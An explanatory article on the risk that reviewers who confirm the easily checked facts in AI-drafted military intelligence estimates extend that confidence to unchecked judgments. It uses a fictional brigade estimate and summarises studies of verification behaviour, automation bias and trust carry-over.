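# Partial checking of AI-drafted estimates: what verified facts do and do not show about unverified judgments

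## What goes wrong when only part of an AI-drafted estimate is checked?

An estimate is a staff or intelligence document that combines facts and assumptions to judge a situation and what may follow. Armed forces and intelligence services write estimates so that a commander or minister can decide before all the facts are known. A military intelligence estimate assesses what a headquarters knows about an enemy to set out what that enemy could do and is most likely to do. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft much of this text, and an officer or analyst reviews the draft before signing it.

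The reviewer rarely has time to check everything. Confirming a place name or a distance takes a minute, but there may be no way to confirm what the enemy intends. The partial-checking trap is the mistake of confirming the claims that are easy to check, then placing the same confidence in claims that nobody checked.

### What an estimate holds, and what a model drafts

*Intelligence Estimate*, an older template from US joint military doctrine, shows the usual order of such a document. It starts with the mission, then covers terrain, weather and transport, followed by the enemy's composition, location, reinforcements, recent movements and supply. These entries are concrete. For example, one sample line lists an airborne division, a place it could reinforce and the eight hours it would need. Later paragraphs weigh the factors for and against each course open to the enemy, and the conclusions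 rank those courses by probability. The head of the intelligence staff signs once for the whole document, including both the factual entries and the ranking.

Army staffs also keep running estimates, which they update during an operation. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists their contents under the US Army's 2022 planning manual: facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. It ranks the conclusions and recommendations as most important.

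*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but that its true effect on human decision making is unexplored. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes one trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff studies its task, the ground and the enemy, by the usual methods. A team of two built software agents on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, an older generation by the time the article appeared. One agent wrote the running estimates. Another used the intelligence annex, the base order and doctrine to write the enemy assessment, including likely enemy dispositions, high-value targets and gaps in the intelligence. A third merged their output into problem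 and mission statements, and a fourth compiled the briefing from the other agents' products without access to the original scenario. The pair finished in two hours, including an hour spent setting up the agents, while the fourteen students took about five.

The two authors rated the AI briefing at 60 percent equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent once they excluded the slides that depend on graphics. This is their own rating of a single classroom run, and it measures how closely the briefing resembled the human staff's, not whether its assessment of the enemy was correct. They also asked whether an AI persona could stand in for expertise that a staff lacks, and concluded that in intelligence it could. A staff that uses a model in this way has a fluent enemy assessment but perhaps nobody who could have written one, so it may also have nobody well placed to judge it.

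### Why some claims cost more to check

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) clearly illustrates how claims differ. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, describes an officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight. The officer points to the map and says that "at this location there is a new airfield", with a longest runway of 10,000 feet. He goes on, "It is almost certainly a military airfield." He then says that the terrain would let the country, which Kent calls the Blanks, lengthen the runways and bring the field into its system of strategic staging bases, and that it is possible they will. In a more daring version, he says that "sooner or later they probably will".

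In Kent's example, a photograph shows an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, a statement he considers as close to indisputable fact as one can come. The evidence that the airfield is military is strong but circumstantial. The only aircraft there are military, many stand in protected parking bays, and the support area resembles those of known military bases. Kent reckons that this evidence gets about 90 percent of the way to certainty. The forecast about enlarging the base has almost no evidence behind it, and the answer may be unknowable because the Blanks may not have decided yet. A reviewer who confirms the runway's length on the photograph has learned nothing about whether the Blanks will enlarge the base.

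The length of the runway is a lookup claim, which a reviewer can confirm by consulting a source, a map, a table or a calculation. The military character of the field and the plan to enlarge it are judgments. The drafter infers a judgment, such as an adversary's intent or the likelihood of an event, from evidence, and no single source can confirm it at the time. For a reviewer, the two kinds of claim differ in how much time, access and expertise it takes to find out whether they are right.

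American intelligence agencies require drafters to distinguish facts from judgments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines judgments as conclusions "based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". Looking up the facts tests only the underlying information, so a judgment can still be wrong because of its analysis or assumptions even when every fact is correct. Under the directive, drafters should therefore state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain how the judgment would change if that assumption were wrong.

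How hard a claim is to check depends on who is checking it and when. A photo-interpreter with the film could test the claim about the parked aircraft fairly quickly, but a staff officer without access to the film could not test it at all. For an agent who walked onto the field a month later, "almost certainly a military airfield" would be close to a lookup claim. No access helps with the claim about the enlargement until the Blanks decide. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists cross-checking against trusted sources, consulting several models and asking local experts as ways people make ordinary AI use more reliable, all of which take attention and often money or other resources. Of these, probably only asking an expert helps much with a claim about intent.

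Waiting for the event does not always settle a judgment either. On the scale in ODNI's directive, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. If a drafter calls an attack likely and no attack comes, the judgment may still have been sound, because "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance of no attack. A reviewer also has to know what the drafter is claiming. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, one had meant 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20, so a reviewer could not have checked the judgment without first asking the drafters what they meant.

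An estimate's conclusion depends mostly on these hard-to-check claims. Kent observes that the most important passages of intelligence writing hold far more judgments than statements of fact, because adversaries guard most closely what one most wants to know about them. Here, a key judgment is one that would change the estimate's conclusion if it were wrong, though intelligence services often use the phrase more loosely for any headline finding.

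A single sentence can contain both a verifiable fact and an unverifiable judgment. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied how people check data-driven articles, which is a long way from staff work. One claim in the study began with a statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb, and ended with the inference that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Data can confirm the statistic but not the inference. Most of the participants' misjudgments came from this claim. The study's automated checker was accurate on straightforward claims that data could settle, but it labeled only one of 79 claims "unverifiable", and that was not the claim the researchers had defined as unverifiable.

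### An estimate of forty claims

In a fictional example, a language model drafts an enemy estimate for a brigade headquarters. An enemy regiment has moved up to a river, and the brigade commander must decide when and where to send the reserve. The draft makes 40 claims, five in each of its eight paragraphs.

Thirty are lookup claims. They give the regiment's name and parent division, its distance from each of two bridges, the weight that each bridge can bear, the date of a reconnaissance report, the hour of moonrise, and the manual that sets out how such a regiment normally deploys. The other ten are judgments, most of them in the later paragraphs. Seven fill in the picture: that the regiment's radio silence is deliberate, for instance, or that its fuel would last through about three days of fighting. The remaining three are key judgments:

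- The regiment intends to attack across the river, and is not there merely to hold the bank.
- It will not be ready to attack for at least four days.
- The northern bridge is the more likely crossing.

These three are the basis for the draft's conclusion that the commander can keep the reserve back for now and should then send it north. If any of them is wrong, that conclusion changes.

The reviewer has an hour before the briefing. She uses a map, a table of bridge loads and the log of reports to check 20 of the lookup claims. She finds no errors and signs the estimate.

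| Kind of claim | In the estimate | Confirmed | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup claims | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Judgments that are not key | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Key judgments | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All claims | 40 | 20 | 20 |

By count she has checked half the document. She has checked none of the judgments that decide where the reserve goes.

### The inference and the two conditions it needs

Few reviewers would write their reasoning out, but hers runs like this:

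1. These 20 claims were right.
2. So the drafter is reliable.
3. So the other 20 claims are right.

The opening statement is a sound finding if she read the map properly. Twenty correct names, distances and dates are evidence that the drafter is reliable at names, distances and dates. But in her conclusion she drops that qualification and applies "reliable" to ten more lookup claims, where it may well fit, and to ten judgments, for which the hour's work produced no direct evidence.

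The inference from checked claims to unchecked ones holds only if accuracy on claims that can be looked up predicts accuracy on judgments, and if the checked claims are representative of the rest.

When a human drafts an estimate, accurate facts are some evidence of sound judgment. An analyst who gets every grid reference right has probably taken care, and may have taken the same care with the reasoning, though a careful analyst can still misread an enemy. For a language model, this link between facts and judgments needs separate evidence. The model can copy a bridge's load limit from a table in its input, but it has to infer the enemy's timetable, and skill at copying may be weak evidence of skill at inference.

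The checked claims may not represent even the other lookup claims. If the reviewer checked the 20 that she could settle fastest with her map and log, the remaining ten are harder to check, such as a figure from a report in a foreign language or a citation to a document she cannot open. Errors could easily be more common among them. If she had instead picked her 20 at random from the 30, they would fairly represent the other ten, and she could use sampling theory to calculate how much they show about those ten. They would still not represent the judgments, because she picked only from lookup claims.

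Performance can drop considerably from one body of material to another. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared model-drafted humanitarian situation reports with professionally written ones, using language models as judges. One judge's agreement with human labels was 0.76 for items from the professional reports and 0.47 for items from the machine-written ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Testing that judge on the professional reports alone would have led people to overrate it on the machine-written ones. This is only an analogy for partial checking, because the gap is between two kinds of report, not between facts and judgments.

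The reviewer's 20 checks are still useful, because a wrong fact can undermine a judgment that depends on it. If the northern bridge cannot carry a tank, the claim that the enemy will probably cross there becomes doubtful. Checking facts can therefore refute a key judgment but cannot confirm one, since a drafter can reason badly from 30 correct facts. It also does not reveal what a draft leaves out. In the staff college trial, the AI briefing lacked risk assessments, an omission that Weist and Kepley traced to gaps in the agents' instructions. A reviewer who confirmed every line on the slides could have missed it.

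### How the trap differs from neglect and from careless checking

A reviewer who signs a draft without reading it has no evidence for it and, if pressed, would have to admit that. Weist and Kepley report critics' warning that staffs may uncritically accept a model's polished, doctrinally fluent text, and they answer that rigorous human validation reduces the risk. But they do not specify which claims a validator has to check, and a busy headquarters could easily accept the partial review of the 40-claim estimate as validation. The reviewer's signature may even do more harm than an unread draft would, because a commander can discount a document that he knows nobody has looked at, but if it arrives signed, he cannot tell which 20 claims she checked.

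If a careless reviewer passes a distance of 14 kilometres when the map shows 41, a second reviewer can correct the error. The reviewer in the example gets all 20 checks right. Her mistake comes afterwards, when she treats them as evidence for the rest of the estimate, so more checking of the same kind does not fix it. If she spent another half hour confirming the last ten lookup claims, she would have confirmed all 30 and would very likely be more confident, but she would still have no evidence of her own on whether the regiment means to attack.

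## What do reviewers check, and what do they leave?

The reviewer at the brigade chose her 20 claims by what she could settle with a map, a table and a log. Real reviewers are selective too, though they do not always pick what is cheapest, and some errors survive even in claims that they do check. A wrong claim can get past a reviewer in three ways:

- She never examines it.
- She examines it with a test that could not have exposed the error. For example, she confirms that the manual cited in the draft exists, but does not read its pages on how such a regiment deploys.
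- The evidence against it is in front of her and she misses it.

Researchers have found all three, but they studied members of the public, academics, paid online participants and operators of a simulated control room, not officers reviewing an estimate.

### Claims that nobody examines

Most people say they check a chatbot's answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, a sample matched to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and household income. One open question was whether they check results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always do, and 24 percent said they check rarely or never. About a quarter described comparing the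 output with another source, often a search engine or website. Others may do the same but not have mentioned it, since the question didn't list methods.

Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who follow this rule may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. In the brigade's estimate, a distance of 400 kilometres between two neighbouring bridges would look odd to anyone with a map, but the claim that the regiment needs at least four days to get ready would look plausible even if the true figure were two.

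Other respondents said they check when the subject is important or when a mistake would embarrass them at work, and some said they skip checking because they use AI to save time. Nobody compared these self-reports with the respondents' actual behavior, and respondents may well have overstated how careful they are.

Academic peer reviewers seem to choose more by importance. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed another 203 about inline citations, the references attached to particular claims in a text. Interviewees said they look at the citations a paper's case depends on, such as those that establish a gap in earlier research or describe the best rival methods. They tend to skip citations in the background sections, especially if the argument seems reasonable or fits what they already know.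 Survey respondents also reported checking citations for methods, theory and comparisons more thoroughly than those for background.

People who know a field can tell which claims matter and say they try to check those, which is evidence against the view that reviewers simply check whatever is easiest. But this method depends on knowing the field. One interviewee estimated that a reviewer without deep knowledge of the subject cannot verify 90 percent of the citations, and another avoided making strong criticisms in areas where they lacked confidence. An officer who relies on a model because the staff has no specialist is in a similar position to a reviewer working outside their field.

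The obstacles that respondents reported largely concern the time and effort that checking takes. Time was a problem for 88 percent, finding the exact supporting statement in the source for 63 percent, an unfamiliar subject for 43 percent and access to the cited paper for 40 percent. Of the 188 who consult their conference's reviewer guidelines, about half said that these do not mention checking citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. These findings are also self-reported, and fewer than 5 percent of the people Fang and colleagues invited completed the survey, so reviewers who care about citations may be overrepresented. The questions concerned manuscripts in general, whether or not their authors had used AI.

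In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed sixteen academic researchers, who each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The participants thought aloud as they worked and then gave a short interview. The investigators did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

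What participants checked often depended on how well they knew the subject. When they asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they verified selected points, often because something clashed with their memory of it. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. They therefore checked least where they were least able to notice an error themselves. However, several participants insisted on verifying regardless of how much they knew about the topic.

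Six participants put off checking until they needed the information in their own work. This can be a sensible way to save effort, but the researchers warn that the check may never happen. Six also noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One of them saw that the model had written GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that handles images, and decided that the difference didn't matter for her purpose. Another, who had received inaccurate quotations from a model before, checked one quotation, was satisfied with it, and left three others in the same session unchecked.

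Thinking aloud captures only the decisions that people put into words, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they could not see most quick decisions not to verify. The participants probably skipped more claims than the study recorded.

### Tests that cannot expose the error

Several of the methods the 16 researchers used tested something other than the claim itself. For each method, the table shows what it can establish and what happened when Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw people use it.

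| Method | What a pass can establish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its sources | The model can supply references | One researcher asked three times and got fabricated references in correct academic format, plus the same two partly relevant links |
| Look up the cited work | The work exists | Some links led to a missing page or to a different one |
| Judge the journal or author | The source is reputable | Researchers had to leave the chatbot, since its answers lacked the details they needed |
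| Search the source for the model's wording | Those words appear in it | The search failed when the model had rephrased the passage |
| Put the question to a second model | Two models agree | One researcher noted that the two had some answers in common |

The most common method, which was better than any of these, was to open the original source and read it to see whether it supported the claim. This was laborious because the model seldom indicated where in the source to look. One participant, who distrusted a model's arithmetic, recalculated the values in a programming environment, which, like reading the source, would expose a wrong answer.

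Reviewers can apply even a sound method too generously. The participant who checked a single quotation found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph and accepted it as correct. The model had joined them into one continuous quotation that does not appear in the paper. The quotation passes a check for whether the source contains the idea, but fails a check for whether it reproduces the paper's wording.

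The brigade's reviewer has no source to check for a judgment such as "the regiment intends to cross", but she can read the model's reasons for it. An explanation seems to make the judgment checkable because she can follow the argument and look for flaws.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested when explanations help people reject wrong advice. Its 200 participants, recruited online, read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Above each biography was a prediction from a simple statistical model, a much older type of model than a language model. About half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted in colour the words that had counted most for and against the prediction.

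The experiment measured over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed biographies that the model got wrong but that people working alone would not get wrong in the same way. They gave 30 biographies that the model had misclassified to 12 volunteers, without any AI advice, and dropped those where the volunteers' most common answer matched the model's mistake. From the rest, they chose 14 that ranged from easy to hard.

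They defined difficulty by how far people disagreed. In the first part of the main experiment each participant classified nine of the 14 biographies with no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer for a biography, its difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is there because, with five professions to choose from, at least a fifth of people must choose the most popular answer. If everybody agrees, *d* is 0. If 60 percent agree, it is 0.5, and if the answers are split evenly among all five professions, it is 1. The 14 biographies scored between 0.1, where about 92 percent of people gave the same answer, and 0.66, where about 47 percent did. The score measures how hard it is to choose between plausible answers, not whether the most popular answer is right.

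In the second part, each participant saw the remaining five biographies that the model got wrong, mixed with 14 that it got right. The model was correct about 74 percent of the time, but nobody told the participants this or gave them feedback. Participants agreed with the wrong predictions far more often as the biographies got harder. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the model's mistakes less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies the people who saw the highlights agreed with the mistakes slightly more often.

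Zhang and colleagues suggest that a person needs a reference point to verify a prediction. Suppose a model labels a biography "physician" and highlights the words it relied on. The highlights show a reviewer the model's grounds, but she has to supply the standard for judging them. If she can already see that the biography describes a psychologist, she will notice that the highlighted words are poor grounds for "physician". But if she is torn between the two, she has nothing to compare the words with, and they do favour the model's answer.

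The statistics support this pattern only moderately. The change in the explanations' effect as difficulty rose was significant for agreement with wrong predictions (p = .039) but not for how often people chose the right profession (p = .118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with the decisions people had made without AI, they found no significant difference between explanations and no explanations in any group. The experiment did not directly test their account of why the effect fades. They also warn against generalising from one task and one style of explanation. The explanations in the study were highlighted words, which differ greatly from the fluent paragraph of reasons that a language model can write.

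Whether an explanation helps also depends on what makes the decision hard. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with AI help. A larger maze takes more effort, but anyone who traces the path can find out for certain whether it is right. In that experiment, explanations that made tracing easier did reduce over-reliance on the harder mazes. Some lookup claims resemble the mazes, such as a march time the reviewer would have to work out from five road segments. If the model shows its calculation, she can follow it quickly and catch a mistake. The enemy's intention is more like an ambiguous biography. The draft might, for example, base its four-day estimate on the time the regiment needs to bring up ammunition. An officer who knows how fast such regiments resupply can use that explanation to reject the figure, but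 one who doesn't can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

Participants seemed largely unaware of their own reliance. In an optional survey at the end, 91 of them rated how much they had thought about the AI's prediction in the cases where it was wrong. Their ratings did not differ significantly with difficulty or with explanations, even though they had agreed with the AI's mistakes much more often on the hard biographies. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people about their own checking, including the one by Kelley and colleagues, because respondents can answer honestly without knowing how much they rely on a machine's answer.

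### Errors in plain view

Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms well before language models existed. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey put 24 people in charge of a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the operators could check against the system's readings before ordering a repair. The researchers recorded how much of the necessary information each operator consulted, rather than asking them how careful they had been. At some point the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

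*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of the participants in that experiment followed the wrong diagnosis. In a similar experiment from the same year, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75 percent did. In both, the people who went wrong had generally not verified the diagnosis properly. So most of these errors count as unchecked claims, even though the readings needed to check them were a mouse click away. In the version of the simulator that Manzey and colleagues describe, two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses.

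A minority of those who had consulted every necessary reading still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen, based on their own later experiments. Some operators notice that a reading contradicts the aid but decide to trust the aid anyway. Others look at the reading without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Both look the same as a careful check in a log of what each person opened. Staff who record only which claims a reviewer checked would also be unable to tell these failures from careful checks.

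People who have seen an aid fail may check it more carefully, but perhaps only for the kind of failure they have seen. Manzey and colleagues note that operators who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses unverified. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the experiment in which 75 percent followed the wrong diagnosis. Some of the 24 participants had experienced a different failure during training, in which the aid missed a fault and raised no alarm. They afterwards monitored the alarms more closely but were no more careful with the diagnoses. If the same holds for language models, an officer who has caught a model inventing a citation may become more careful about checking citations but not judgments, though this is an extrapolation from a small laboratory study.

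*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found that experts as well as novices tend to follow faulty aids, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this. This is compatible with the finding that operators become more careful after experiencing failures, because those operators checked more but were still not reliable.

Studies of peer review offer evidence on how people check documents, which are closer to estimates than control panels are. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers that had already passed peer review. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found between 2.6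 and 3 of the nine major errors. Reviewers who had received short training found about three major errors and untrained reviewers about two, but this advantage was no longer apparent six months later. In an earlier experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors planted in one paper.

These counts measure what reviewers reported, so they do not depend on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they checked. But they cannot separate the three kinds of failure. A reviewer who missed an error may have skimmed the passage, checked it in a way that could not expose the problem, or read it closely and failed to notice. Some may have noticed an error and thought it too small to mention. Also, humans wrote the manuscripts and researchers chose the errors, so the figures do not show how many of a language model's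 mistakes a reviewer would catch.

One planted error is similar to the problem of a key judgment. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68 percent of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Both were in the manuscript, so reviewers could have discovered this without a secret source or a future event. Confirming each result separately would not have exposed the error, because reviewers had to check whether the conclusions followed from the results.

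## Why does a passed check raise confidence in the rest?

After 20 clean checks, the brigade's reviewer could trust the draft's names and distances more but remain as unsure as before whether the regiment will attack. The partial-checking trap depends on her confidence spreading to that judgment too. Researchers have studied how people predict a model's next answer from its last one, how trust carries over between tasks, and how citations affect belief. Some of their results support the idea that confidence spreads this way, and others count against it.

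### Predicting one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what they call the human generalization function. This is the rule that takes what a person has seen a model get right or wrong and gives that person's belief about whether it will get a different question right. If *b*(*x*) is someone's belief that the model will answer question *x* correctly, and *b*(*x* | *x′*) is the same belief after seeing its answer to question *x′*, the change is

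Δ = *b*(*x* | *x′*) − *b*(*x*)

In the brigade's estimate, *x′* might be the load limit of a bridge and *x* the time the regiment needs to get ready. The trap occurs only if Δ is larger than the evidence justifies.

Vafa and colleagues asked online respondents to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. They did not know which model they were judging. The questions came from two standard tests for language models and covered 79 tasks, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after predictions.

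For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers so trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used more of those pairs in later rounds of the survey. On 492 new pairs, BERT separated those that changed beliefs from those that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler method, which used only whether the first answer was right, scored 0.60. People's generalizations therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

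This pattern does not fit easily with the simplest account of the trap. In BERT's predictions, the average chance that a person would change their belief was 32 percent after a correct answer and 46 percent after a wrong one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. In another, a correct answer about a television sitcom did not affect beliefs about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues warn that their reading of such examples does not hold universally. But if the reviewer generalizes in this way, each correct load limit should add little to her belief in the four-day estimate.

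She could still end up overconfident. If she already thought highly of the model, she can keep that opinion after a clean check, whereas an error would have lowered it. She has also seen 20 correct claims, while the survey's respondents saw one answer at a time, and many small increases in confidence might add up.

The researchers also compared these beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. They scored each prediction as

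*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it would be right, and *α* is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone with weight *α* would use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That is 50 percent if *α* is 1, and 99 percent if *α* is 99. After the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 did best of the eight at the 50 percent threshold, with 0.569. At 99 percent it did worst, with 0.379, against 0.392 for a much smaller model called Alpaca. When mistakes were costly, the most capable model was slightly worse at being right where people expected it to be.

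Newer models have since replaced all eight in that ranking, the gap was small, and BERT simulated what respondents would believe. An example with real respondents is easier to interpret. People who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem. Meta's Llama-2 solved the economics problem but not the arithmetic one.

### When generalizing is sensible

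When a person drafts an estimate, it is often sensible to have more confidence in the unchecked judgments if the checked facts are accurate. Accurate facts suggest that the drafter was careful, and people who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others.

A small comparison by Vafa and colleagues suggests that this habit works better on people than on language models. They repeated the survey with only high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and told respondents that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which, so respondents could not use a different rule for each. When a person had answered, the more confident respondents were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was. The link between confidence and performance was less clear for the language models. The comparison covered two subjects, 585 pairs of questions and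 the answers of only 15 people, and it used models from 2024 or earlier.

The reviewer, then, would be wrongly assuming that a language model's abilities go together as a colleague's do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which compared how people view themselves, other humans and AI agents, found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated and continue to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

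### Trust that carries over

More recently, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed people's beliefs about an AI as they moved from one kind of task to another, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The 240 participants used what appeared to be a single AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

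Participants' ratings of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing any of its work on that task. At that rate, a reviewer who rated the model at 95 percent after her map checks would rate it 9 to 12 points higher when she began on the judgments than if she had rated it at 65. The statistical model adjusted for differences in people's general optimism, so optimism alone is unlikely to explain the link.

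The experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows that people carry over some of their trust in an AI between tasks as different as grammar and pictures. Participants mostly decided whether to rely on the AI based on how accurate they believed it was. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust as the rational response, because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who doesn't know how a system works could reasonably take good results on one task as weak evidence about another.

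*Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that users who had reported more trust in an AI after one interaction were more likely to follow its wrong advice in the next, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 depending on the task. Users who had reported little trust were more likely to reject good advice. The researchers grouped interactions by trust level before calculating these correlations, which smooths out differences between individuals, so the link for any one user is probably weaker.

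One possible explanation is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike named in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He examined how army officers rated their subordinates and found that their ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed with one another more closely than he thought the qualities themselves could. He concluded that an officer's general impression of a man influenced every separate rating. A reviewer under the same influence would form a good impression of the draft while checking the bridges, and that impression would affect her view of the enemy's timetable even if she had no opinion on whether the two abilities are related. The carry-over between grammar and pictures is what a halo effect would produce, but the effect fits the survey by Vafa and colleagues less well, because people there updated for some pairs of questions and not for others.

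Attribute substitution is another possible explanation. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, without noticing. The reviewer has to decide whether the regiment really needs four days. She cannot work that out in an hour, but she can easily say whether the draft has been accurate so far, and she may give that answer to the harder question. She would then have formed no view of the four-day claim itself, so asking her to assess it separately and give her reasons should lower her confidence considerably. The same request should change much less if she had deliberately reasoned that a drafter who is good at facts is good at timetables. None of the experiments on AI described here distinguishes between these two possibilities.

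### Errors on easy tasks

If people lose trust in a machine when it fails at something easy, a check that finds no such failure helps preserve their trust. Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested whether easy failures reduce trust in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006). Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid, which made mistakes on easy trials for some of them and only on difficult trials for others. Participants whose aid had made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials.

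One possible reason, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI*, is that people judge an AI by how hard a task would be for a human. In their account, people treat failure at a task that humans find easy, or success at one that humans find hard, as very informative about the AI's overall performance. Their laboratory experiments showed that this habit distorts people's beliefs, since an AI can fail at a task that humans find easy and still do well in general.

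On this account, success at easy tasks should do little to raise confidence. But a claim that is easy to check may look hard to produce. Anyone can confirm a bridge's load limit from a table, but a human drafter who got 20 such details right from memory would seem impressive. A reviewer who pictures that person while reading the model's draft could take the 20 correct details as a sign of expertise.

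The evidence on easy errors is weaker for generative AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success, so a higher bid meant more confidence in the tool.

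More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected a larger effect, partly because Papenmeier and colleagues had found that people rate a predictive model as less accurate when it fails at tasks described as easy. This experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on simple diagrams did reduce how useful participants said they expected AI to be.

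Anthis and colleagues therefore leave it uncertain whether easy errors reduce people's willingness to use generative AI more than other errors do. Everyone in their experiment saw at least one failure, so the experiment did not test how people respond when, like the reviewer, they see none.

### Citations and the people who check them

A draft can gain trust because readers can check it, even if none of them do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations that a web search had found for the answer, while others got random citations taken from the results for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it revealed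 a web address.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The abstract reports that even random citations increased trust, but the results support this only weakly. In the main analysis, a citation added 0.39 points, but a random one added 0.27 less, or about 0.13 points more than no citation. The only direct comparison in the results, between uncited answers and answers whose random citations participants had looked at, showed no significant difference.

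Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 percent), although 42 percent of those who saw citations checked at least once. People who checked gave lower trust ratings. This may not be evidence against the trap, in which checking is supposed to make people more confident, because participants chose when to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt prompted the checking. They had predicted the lower ratings from a theory that treats trust as a willingness not to monitor someone.

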